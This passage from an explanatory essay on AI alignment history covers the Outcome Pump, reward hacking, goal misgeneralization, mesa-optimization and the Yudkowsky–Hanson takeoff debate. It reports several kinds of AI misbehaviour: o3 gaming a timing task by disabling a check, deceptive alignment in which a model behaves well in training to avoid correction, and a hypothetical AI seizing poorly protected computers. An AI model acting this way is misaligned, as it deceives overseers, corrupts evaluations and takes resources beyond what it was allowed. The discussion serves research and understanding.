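The section of their essay headed "Eutopia is fragile" doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and it uses a different standard. He meant that a future with the wrong goals would be dull and pointless, and that nobody would mourn its loss. They score each future as a fraction of the best feasible one, so a society can score close to zero and still be, in their words, "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Yudkowsky wanted to ensure that the future inherited human values, whereas MacAskill fears that people might lock in the unreflective values of the early twenty-first century and lose most of what further moral progress would have brought, though he accepts that values could also drift into worthlessness.

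A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The fragility of good futures is therefore a reason for pessimism only if too few people aim at them or if they aim badly. MacAskill thinks it unlikely that future people will find the target by default. He recommends that people avoid committing to any particular ideal now and work towards a society where many moral views can flourish and the important choices remain open.

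## Goals stated wrongly and goals learned wrongly

People who know what future they want must still give that goal to the machines that will help build it. Goal misspecification happens when designers state an objective that differs from what they want. Goal misgeneralization happens when they train a system on a suitable objective, but it learns a different goal that matches the intended one on the training data and diverges from it elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers had already run into examples when Yudkowsky described versions of both problems, but they had not yet settled on these names.

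### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, puts you in a wheelchair outside a burning building with your aged mother inside. In your pocket is an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that changes how likely events are. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time more often after some outcomes than after others. If it resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin ends up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general:

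new probability of an outcome ∝ ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

The Pump doesn't take instructions in English. You hold up a photo of your mother, the scanners pick out her body, and you make the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air, rapidly away from the centre. The Pump also has a Regret Button, and any future in which you press it has a reset probability of nearly 1. A burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button. The rule covers only whether you press the button, so a future in which you can't press it scores as well as one in which you don't want to.

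If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could forbid that too, but you would also have to say how much her health matters compared with her life, whether a rescue may traumatize her, and whether it may kill the family dog or a stranger. Each patch adds one of your judgements to a list that grows towards including every judgement you would ever make. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

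In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He replied, as in the dispute with Barnett, that the difficulty is in what an AI has to want, not in what it can understand. The text supports him, since the Pump isn't an AI and understands nothing. But part of the difficulty comes from the Pump's interface, which accepts only a photo and a distance. If the machine understood English, you could refer to all your values in a few words.

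The outcome of the story also depends on how strongly the Pump favours extra distance. Suppose that without the Pump, a rescuer has one chance in 100 of carrying your mother out and an explosion has one chance in a million of throwing her out, so the rescue is 10,000 times likelier. In the essay's example of a machine that spits out money, a $100 payout is ten times as likely to escape a reset as a $10 payout. If the Pump favoured the explosion over the rescue by the same factor of ten, the rescue would still be 1,000 times likelier. The explosion becomes likelier only if the factor exceeds 10,000. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, later used this idea in her design for a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of seeking the best one. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about very strong optimization, and he exempts genies that aren't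 very powerful or intelligent.

### Rewards that miss the point

Engineers face a milder form of the problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start, collecting a reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

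A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy. The designer assigns a value to every position and gives the program an extra reward equal to the change in value at each step. If later rewards aren't discounted, these extra rewards add up to exactly zero over any path that returns to its starting point. This is better than the patches in Yudkowsky's story because one rule removes the gain from every loop. However, it only stops the extra rewards from doing harm, and the designer still has to get the main reward right.

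In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, reported that in one run of a task to write fast code, OpenAI's model o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timer wait for the computation to finish. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could often see the scoring code, but in under 1% on a larger and more varied set. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. These answers fit Yudkowsky's 2024 note better than the popular picture of a genie that misunderstands its instructions.

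The idea of goal misspecification is older than the essay. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and he too used stories about magic wishes. The bicycle experiment came nine years before the essay. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped establish reward hacking as a research topic, and researchers who study it could draw on cases like these without having read Yudkowsky.

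The Outcome Pump did spread. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), an introduction for newcomers by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran SIAI, retells the story and recommends thinking of an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump, not a "super-butler". Yudkowsky's essay therefore passed on an existing idea, at least among people close to him. Its more original part is the argument that the patches never end, which belongs to his case for the complexity of value.

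### Smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that relatively simple machines learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He also argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network, and that even this kind could learn to tell smileys from human faces.

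In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied in August 2008 that telling two things apart is easier than sorting them the way somebody wants. Suppose the training examples are three smiles marked "yes" and some frowns, cats, boats and cars marked "no". Two concepts can fit every example but disagree about whether a molecular smiley the machine meets later is a smile. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two groups. No feasible set of examples can rule out all the wrong divisions. Which of the remaining divisions the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another.

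People rule out the molecular smiley as a smile because they know what they want the AI to do. If the task were to classify paintings, they might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky uses the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the mistake of expecting a simple word like "smile" or "good" to convey these unstated judgements.

Knowing how many concepts are possible helps little in predicting which one a real learner will choose, for the same reason that counting possible minds doesn't help predict which ones people will build. Legg made a stronger objection in the comments. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal because it was too shallow to capture the intention behind it. But he thought intelligence required reliable, deep abstractions, so a superintelligence might make smileys if that was its goal, but it wouldn't mistake them for happy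 people. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered that an AI might be able to build smarter successors before it understood human values well, and that by then it could be too late to correct them.

Hibbard is right that a superintelligence would know the difference. But in his design, that knowledge wouldn't change the goal, which is already fixed as the simple machine's concept of happiness. His reply would be much stronger if engineers kept retraining that concept as the system improved.

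Yudkowsky adds that learning the category perfectly wouldn't be enough. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. A superintelligence could instead wire human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. It would have learned exactly what its designers asked for, but they would have specified the wrong goal. One reader thought the smileys were a terrible example and suggested a more plausible one, an AI that drugs the water supply to keep everyone content.

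### The tank classifier

*Magical Categories* also contains a famous story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all 100 photos they held back, but it does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The researchers took the tank photos on cloudy days and the empty forest photos on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

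Keeping back half the photos for testing guards against a network that has merely memorized its examples, but not against a flaw that both halves share. A good test score is evidence about new cases only if they come from the same source as the test photos, and the Pentagon's photos came from a different source.

Yudkowsky said that he had seen several versions of the story but had never found an original source, and that he didn't know whether it was true. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, which disagree about the details, and found no record of the project. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that he thought the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on detecting tanks and had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. In his version, the pictures with tanks were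 the sunny ones. If he remembered correctly, the story began as his guess about what might have gone wrong. The statistical point is sound either way, but the story is not a documented experiment.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported a real experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives 10 points, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

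The researchers chose CoinRun because it separates failures of ability from failures of goals. An agent that has lost its ability falls into a pit. To define a failure of goals, they compare how likely an agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with how likely it would be if the agent were a program with no goal, averaged over such programs. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and the explanation with a goal fits better. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 test, under which something is worth treating as a mind if stating what it wants shortens the description of what happens. An observer can still guess the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so the researchers ran further tests, which favoured "move right".

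The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that lay in its way, and its small advantage may have come from being better at staying alive.

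Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a DeepMind paper, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. Yudkowsky worried about cases like the molecular smiley, which nobody thinks of until a much more capable system produces them.

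Language models can also generalize from examples in unexpected ways. Filan (2025) interviewed Owain Evans about an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code and it began giving cartoonishly evil answers to innocent questions. The researchers chose bad examples on purpose, so this isn't strictly goal misgeneralization. But the examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "behave badly", and the model's behaviour matched the broader description.

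The essay comes close to describing goal misgeneralization, but Hibbard's smile machine learns a faulty reward and then pursues it faithfully, much like the over-optimized reward models that Gao and his colleagues studied. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct throughout.

Yudkowsky continued his dispute with Hibbard in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which cites Hibbard's article and a later message from him. Langosco and his colleagues got their ideas for two further experiments from posts by Matthew Barnett and Evan Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. Those ideas came through the community Yudkowsky founded, but there is no sign that they came from *Magical Categories*. The essay is best described as anticipating the later work, though with so much contact nobody can show that the work was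 fully independent. The essay only relayed the general point that a learner may pick up the wrong pattern, since the tank story was already old.

### Taste buds and screwdrivers

In one of those two experiments, Langosco and his colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests and had become something like an end, a change Yudkowsky had described in 2007 in human desires.

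*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) explains how this happens in evolution. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. The same taste now leads them to ice cream. Nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a different screw because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool.

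The title adapts a sentence by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which Yudkowsky quotes at the top of the essay. The essay doesn't mention AI, so applying it to machines requires treating training as the counterpart of natural selection.

### Risks from Learned Optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this idea its technical vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself, which only keeps water in, is not. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its score. Gradient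 descent is therefore an optimizer, and if the network it produces also searches for good plans, that network is a second one. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word it gives as the opposite of "meta".

Each has its own objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal happened to produce good behaviour in training. Making the base objective match what the programmers want is the outer alignment problem, and making the mesa-objective match the base objective is the inner alignment problem. In symbols, training looks for weights θ such that

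θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the network's behaviour. The base objective O_base scores only that behaviour, not the goal O_mesa behind it. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors scores the same as one that seeks red things. Their scores differ once the doors are blue.

The paper also gives a simple model of when training will produce an optimizer. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of selection, a unit for which Hubinger and colleagues cite *Measuring Optimization Power*. Those bits can go into ready-made responses, divided among all the situations the system will meet, or into an ability to search, which works in every situation. If each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of selection to build, all 1,000 would produce 20. Ready-made responses are better with 10 situations, because they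 provide 100 bits in each, but searching is better with 100 situations, where they provide only 10. The model makes many simplifications, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives a reason to expect more internal search in systems that face more varied situations.

Evolution illustrates several points in the argument. It produced plants, which rely on fixed responses, and humans, who can plan and sometimes decide not to have children. The analogy also helps explain why a learned goal might be a stand-in for the real one. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly reduces her chance of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain requires much less reasoning. Yudkowsky had given a similar explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

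The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer that understands the base objective but has a different goal may behave well in training to avoid being changed, then stop once that threat has gone. A commenter on *Magical Categories* made much the same point in 2008 about an AI that wants as many smiles as possible. Such an AI would get very few smiles by pleasing its programmers compared with the number it could produce later, so its main reason to behave well while it was weak would be to trick them.

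### How far training resembles evolution

Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each weight in a network directly. A human genome has about three billion letters and a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't specify most of what a person learns to want. Early humans also had no way to discover that genes existed, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so later training could in principle use a concept the model already has.

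Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, developed the objection in 2023. He thinks training an AI is more like a person learning over a lifetime than like evolution shaping the brain. Ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, but people who like it today have eaten it, and their brains rewarded them for it. On this view, developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want, which is a much less alarming lesson than the one people usually draw. Unlike evolution, developers can also deliberately inspect a system, add examples where it goes wrong and train it again.

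Defenders can reply that the inner alignment problem doesn't depend on DNA. Gradient descent also selects for behaviour, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though training adjusted its weights directly. Human learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either, because people usually end up wanting friends or music, not the reward signal in their brains. The paper's account of search has also become more relevant. In 2019 Hubinger and his colleagues noted that developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured ready-made responses. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so more of the computation now happens after training.

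These replies show that the problem can arise under gradient descent, not that it usually will. Pope's objection shows that evolution's failure to make humans want fitness isn't enough to conclude that training will fail to make AI want what we want. Anyone who predicts that failure needs evidence from trained systems, and the CoinRun results are mixed, since the agent learned the wrong goal but a small change to the training data largely prevented this. *The Selfish Machine* criticizes a separate argument, that AI systems will evolve through competition and become selfish, and doesn't settle whether training resembles evolution.

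The 2007 essay takes its biology from Tooby and Cosmides. Its connection to the 2019 paper is less direct. Hubinger and colleagues cite neither that essay nor *Thou Art Godshatter*, but they cite Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a later page by Yudkowsky on how natural selection produced brains with goals of their own, and say they hope to replace its terminology. According to Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization*, that page probably dates from 2016, and Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on the SL4 mailing list. MIRI supported the research, and Hubinger had been an intern there, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. Hubinger and colleagues therefore took the analogy from Yudkowsky's circle, and in part from Yudkowsky himself, but the documented source is the Arbital page.

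Langosco and colleagues instead credit the comparison with evolution to Satinder Singh and colleagues, who worked in mainstream reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues also noted in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a substitute. On LessWrong, however, people kept returning to the 2007 essay. Alex Turner linked to it in 2022 when he argued that trained systems usually don't pursue reward itself. The blogger Scott Alexander used the same passage about evolution to explain both mesa-optimizers and adaptation-executers, as he mentions in his Astral Codex Ten post *Willpower, Human and Machine*.

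## Fast takeoff and the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

A flaw in a machine's goals matters less if people have years to notice and correct it, but Yudkowsky expected them to have far less time. He argued that an AI able to improve itself could go from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability within hours or weeks, and that this could happen in a single project without comparable progress elsewhere. He called this a "hard takeoff" or "foom", and later writers usually call it a "fast takeoff". Hanson disagreed, and the two debated the question in dozens of posts on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts.

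Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Yudkowsky's figure was only a lower bound, since he wrote on 1 December that a fast, local jump in ability was something "we are likely to see".

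### What "takeoff" can mean

The word "takeoff" covers at least four questions. How long will it take to get from human-level to vastly superhuman AI? Will there be warning, or will ability jump after a long quiet period? Will one project leave everyone else behind, or will the whole economy speed up together? Will progress come mainly from AI improving itself, or from human researchers and better hardware?

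How fast a takeoff would be and how local it would be are separate questions. Hanson thought the world should watch for a transition, sometime in the next century, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. If the economy now doubles about every sixteen years, it would then double every two months or even every week. That would be a very fast takeoff, but Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and countries. A secret government project that took ten years to build a superintelligence would be much slower and much more local. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

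On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than hours. He expected a faster one because he saw no reason for a machine to keep to human timescales. A processor that performs two billion steps a second gets through about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A slow takeoff would therefore depend much more on secrecy than one completed in a weekend.

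### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, explains how steady effort can produce uneven progress. Sometimes one advance makes the next one easier. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also fed people who could spend their lives thinking about one subject. Yudkowsky guessed that a similar chain of improvements had separated humans from chimpanzees, with each change in the brain making another possible.

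A more regular version is a loop, in which the output of one round becomes the input of the next. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction fades if each split causes fewer than one more on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Fermi calculated that the pile would pass an average of one between its 56th and 57th layers. When it did, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. Fermi kept the pile running for 28 minutes, long enough to multiply the intensity about 16,000 times at that doubling rate.

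Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because the same reaction can happen in a reactor over and over, while an AI has to find a new improvement each time. He also described "insight", a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. An AI that gained insight into how intelligence works might skip much of the trial and error of natural selection.

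The next day he wrote about programs that improve themselves. An optimizing compiler translates a program into a form that runs faster, and you can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find a few more improvements. The second round adds 4% of the original speed and the third adds 0.8%. However often you repeat this, the total gain never exceeds 25%. Lenat's program EURISKO did better in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules, and became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it eventually ran out of useful changes to make, and Lenat couldn't improve it any further.

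Yudkowsky therefore knew that most self-improving programs would fizzle out. *Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why he thought a good enough AI would be different. Human researchers improve their tools and methods, but with the brains evolution gave them. An AI that could rewrite its own ways of thinking would improve the researcher itself. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns a steady income into compound growth. He expected a complicated process that feeds back into itself like this to either stall or explode, because growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

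Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would be good came from human evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as you would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. If intelligence had become rapidly harder to improve as brains got better, the last steps to human ability should have required a vastly bigger brain or far more time. But natural selection completed them in a few million years, without any understanding. One reader objected that we would see a smooth path to human intelligence however rare such paths are, because only creatures at the end of one can ask the question. Michael Vassar, who later ran SIAI, replied that this effect should have sped up the whole history of life, not just the last stretch.

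*Hard Takeoff* adds that an AI might find a large stock of resources it could use. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years at its current speed. It then takes over thousands of poorly protected computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents computers. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. He expected the biggest jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and so could rewrite both its own code and the field's standard textbook.

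Yudkowsky thought the details were too messy to predict the exact course of a takeoff. A commenter asked how he could then rule out a gradual one. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate, without predicting an asteroid's exact path, how small a target it would have to pass through to hit Earth. Astronomers can measure that target, but nobody had a comparable way to measure how many possible AIs would improve gradually.

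### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson opened his side of the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. It asks investors to fund secret work on a set of tools, which it will use repeatedly to improve those same tools. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to emerge suddenly and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

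The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a few key insights weren't enough, because good tools also depend on thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

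Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice, and that the result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. The distinction is fair and weakens Engelbart as a precedent. But it doesn't show that a machine working on its own intelligence would find enough improvements to keep going, which was the point in dispute.

Hanson also argued that, because it is easy to invent a concept that fits a few distant events, people should first test whether it is useful in cases they can study closely. Economists had spent decades testing ideas about growth in this way, whereas Yudkowsky had built his idea of optimization around a handful of events such as the origin of life. By Hanson's count, the overall growth rate had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.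 Dozens of other factors had appeared without having that effect. He granted that AIs able to redesign themselves would be new, but saw no reason to expect this one factor to cause another jump.

Past transitions also made Hanson doubt that one AI project could leave the rest behind. Chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned, so humans took nearly all the gains. Farmers could copy other farmers, and countries could copy British industry, so latecomers still did well. Information had spread more and more easily over time, and he expected AI developers to learn from one another too.

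Yudkowsky asked which well-tested ideas would have let someone predict human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson admitted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Forecasters who follow Hanson's rule of relying on well-tested ideas can therefore miss an unprecedented event. Ignoring the rule risks false alarms, though, because people can call almost any invention unprecedented, and most inventions have not changed the world's growth rate.

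### A million copies of one loyal worker

Hanson thought that the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, software copies of particular human brains. He expected investors to hold back while a project with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, and dozens of groups to try once such a project cost less than a billion. The first group to succeed might be a year ahead of its rivals. It would be tempted to sell copies as workers, which could earn trillions but would also help its secrets leak. Hanson therefore expected the economy to grow much faster without any one firm controlling it.

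Shulman argued that copying could have the opposite effect. A government could scan a few brilliant and loyal people and run millions of copies at high speed, creating a workforce that began with identical aims. It could test the copies for loyalty and regularly replace them with earlier versions before their values drifted. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Factions were a reasonable concern, but Shulman's plan to restore saved versions addressed it. Shulman had also shown that a takeoff could be local without any brilliant new design, because software is so easy to copy.

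Yudkowsky objected that Hanson expected engineers to make emulations far cheaper to run without also learning how to make them smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably be much more detailed than necessary, and that the early savings would come from removing the excess detail.

### Architecture or content

On 7 December Hanson concluded that their main disagreement was about locality, and that this depended on how much of intelligence lies in a system's architecture rather than its content. He used "architecture" for the basic design that is hard to change piece by piece, and "content" for the many separate pieces of knowledge that a system collects. If content matters most, and developers share standards and buy knowledge from one another, the AI industry could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. If a few deep discoveries about design matter most,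 whoever makes them first could have an enormous lead.

Hanson calculated that twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Three days later he estimated that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to grow by a factor of about 10^20 within a week. Yudkowsky said that sounded wrong. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing an AI to the critical point. Growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million would then get it to nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, and further growth would follow. Hanson's twenty doublings would be enough for that middle stage, so the two were partly arguing about what an AI needs before it becomes dangerous.

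Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the failure of EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that his program learned slowly because it knew so little, so he built Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, because hardly anything would connect its statements to the world if you replaced its English labels with random strings. He compared this to training a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" when you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights.

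In 2010 Hanson made fun of this view by applying it to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there have organized themselves, though nobody fully understands how that organization works. He imagined geniuses discovering a mathematical theory of cities, using it to design a far better one, and spending the profits on conquering the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get a great many details right, and he thought minds were similar.

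The two also debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees can't function as scientists, and that humans must owe their dominance to powerful features of brain design. Hanson explained the same facts by culture. He argued that people can pass on what they learn through language, so their knowledge accumulates, but that this ability gives a species little advantage until it is good enough at it. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 in a vote before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 in a vote afterwards. Hanson said people probably learned little about him from the vote, since contrarians usually win such debates.

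Even if Hanson was right about locality, that would not have made the future safe. Yudkowsky also feared a takeoff by many AIs, because he thought they could easily agree to exclude slow, unproductive humans from their legal system. Hanson thought the AIs would need that system to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten it by robbing one group within it. Neither said much about how AIs might change the rules gradually, as human societies have often done when one group lost its bargaining power.

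### A small model of the feedback

A simple equation makes the disagreement clearer. It is only an illustration, and neither man proposed it as a forecast. Let I be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at this rate:

growth rate of I = I^k

The exponent k measures how much a gain in ability helps to produce the next one. It is not the multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor, although Yudkowsky uses the same letter for that. If k is 0, ability makes no difference and growth is a straight line. If k is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. For any other value, the solution is:

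I at time t = (1 + (1 − k) × t)^(1/(1 − k))

| k | Ability at time 1 | Ability at time 2 | Ability at time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 29 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – |

With k at 1.5, ability becomes infinite at time 2. No real machine could do that, so the result means only that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

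The table partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Steady exponential growth requires k to be exactly 1, and a k even slightly above 1 eventually leads to an explosion. But he draws too sharp a line between stalling and exploding, at least in this model. Ability at time 4 is 29 when k is 0.9 and 165 when it is 1.1, and neither looks like a stall or a sudden explosion. The compiler stalled for a different reason, which is that it had almost nothing left to improve.

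One unit of time in the equation could be a day or a decade. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made this point about Yudkowsky's own compound-interest formula, where the growth rate can take any value and there is no cutoff between fast and slow. You would need to know that rate as well as k to predict how long a takeoff lasts. The equation could also describe the growth of either one AI or a whole industry.

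Economists had used equations of this kind long before 2008. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which researchers produce new ideas by working with existing ones, and the exponent on existing ideas is 1. Charles Jones argued in 1995 that the exponent had to be lower, because the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had not sped up. If the true exponent is 0.5 for ideas and 0.75 for researchers, then k is 0.5 with a fixed number of human researchers. If AI takes over the research, and its effective workforce grows in proportion to what it knows, the exponents add up to 1.25 and the solution becomes infinite at time 4. This puts Yudkowsky's strongest argument in Hanson's language: even if past growth was gradual and diminishing returns are real, future growth can be explosive because machines have replaced the part of the process that used to stay fixed.

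Hanson's best reply was that you can always get runaway growth on paper if you choose two factors that help each other and ignore everything that slows them down. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially. Suppose k is 1.5 in the equation, but the AI must test its ideas on a limited number of computers, so its growth can never exceed 5 per unit of time. Growth reaches that limit at about time 0.8, and by time 4 the AI's ability is only about 19, compared with 55 if k were 1 and there were no limit.

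Phil Goetz made a similar objection in the comments on *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argued that chip makers had kept up their rate of progress only by investing ever larger sums, so an AI that studied nothing but its own improvement might gain less and less from the same effort. Yudkowsky asked him to name something that would hold an AI back, apart from diminishing returns that history had already made unlikely. Slow experiments are one candidate. Yudkowsky could answer that a smarter AI would need fewer of them, but how many fewer is still unknown.

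### *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 with a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reprinted as the last chapter of his book with Hanson. It examines the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability you get by putting cognitive work back into faster computers, larger brains or better mental designs. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curves it assumed for these returns and say which ones the historical record rules out. This was a concession to Hanson's way of arguing, because it made economic growth one of the things a theory of takeoff had to explain.

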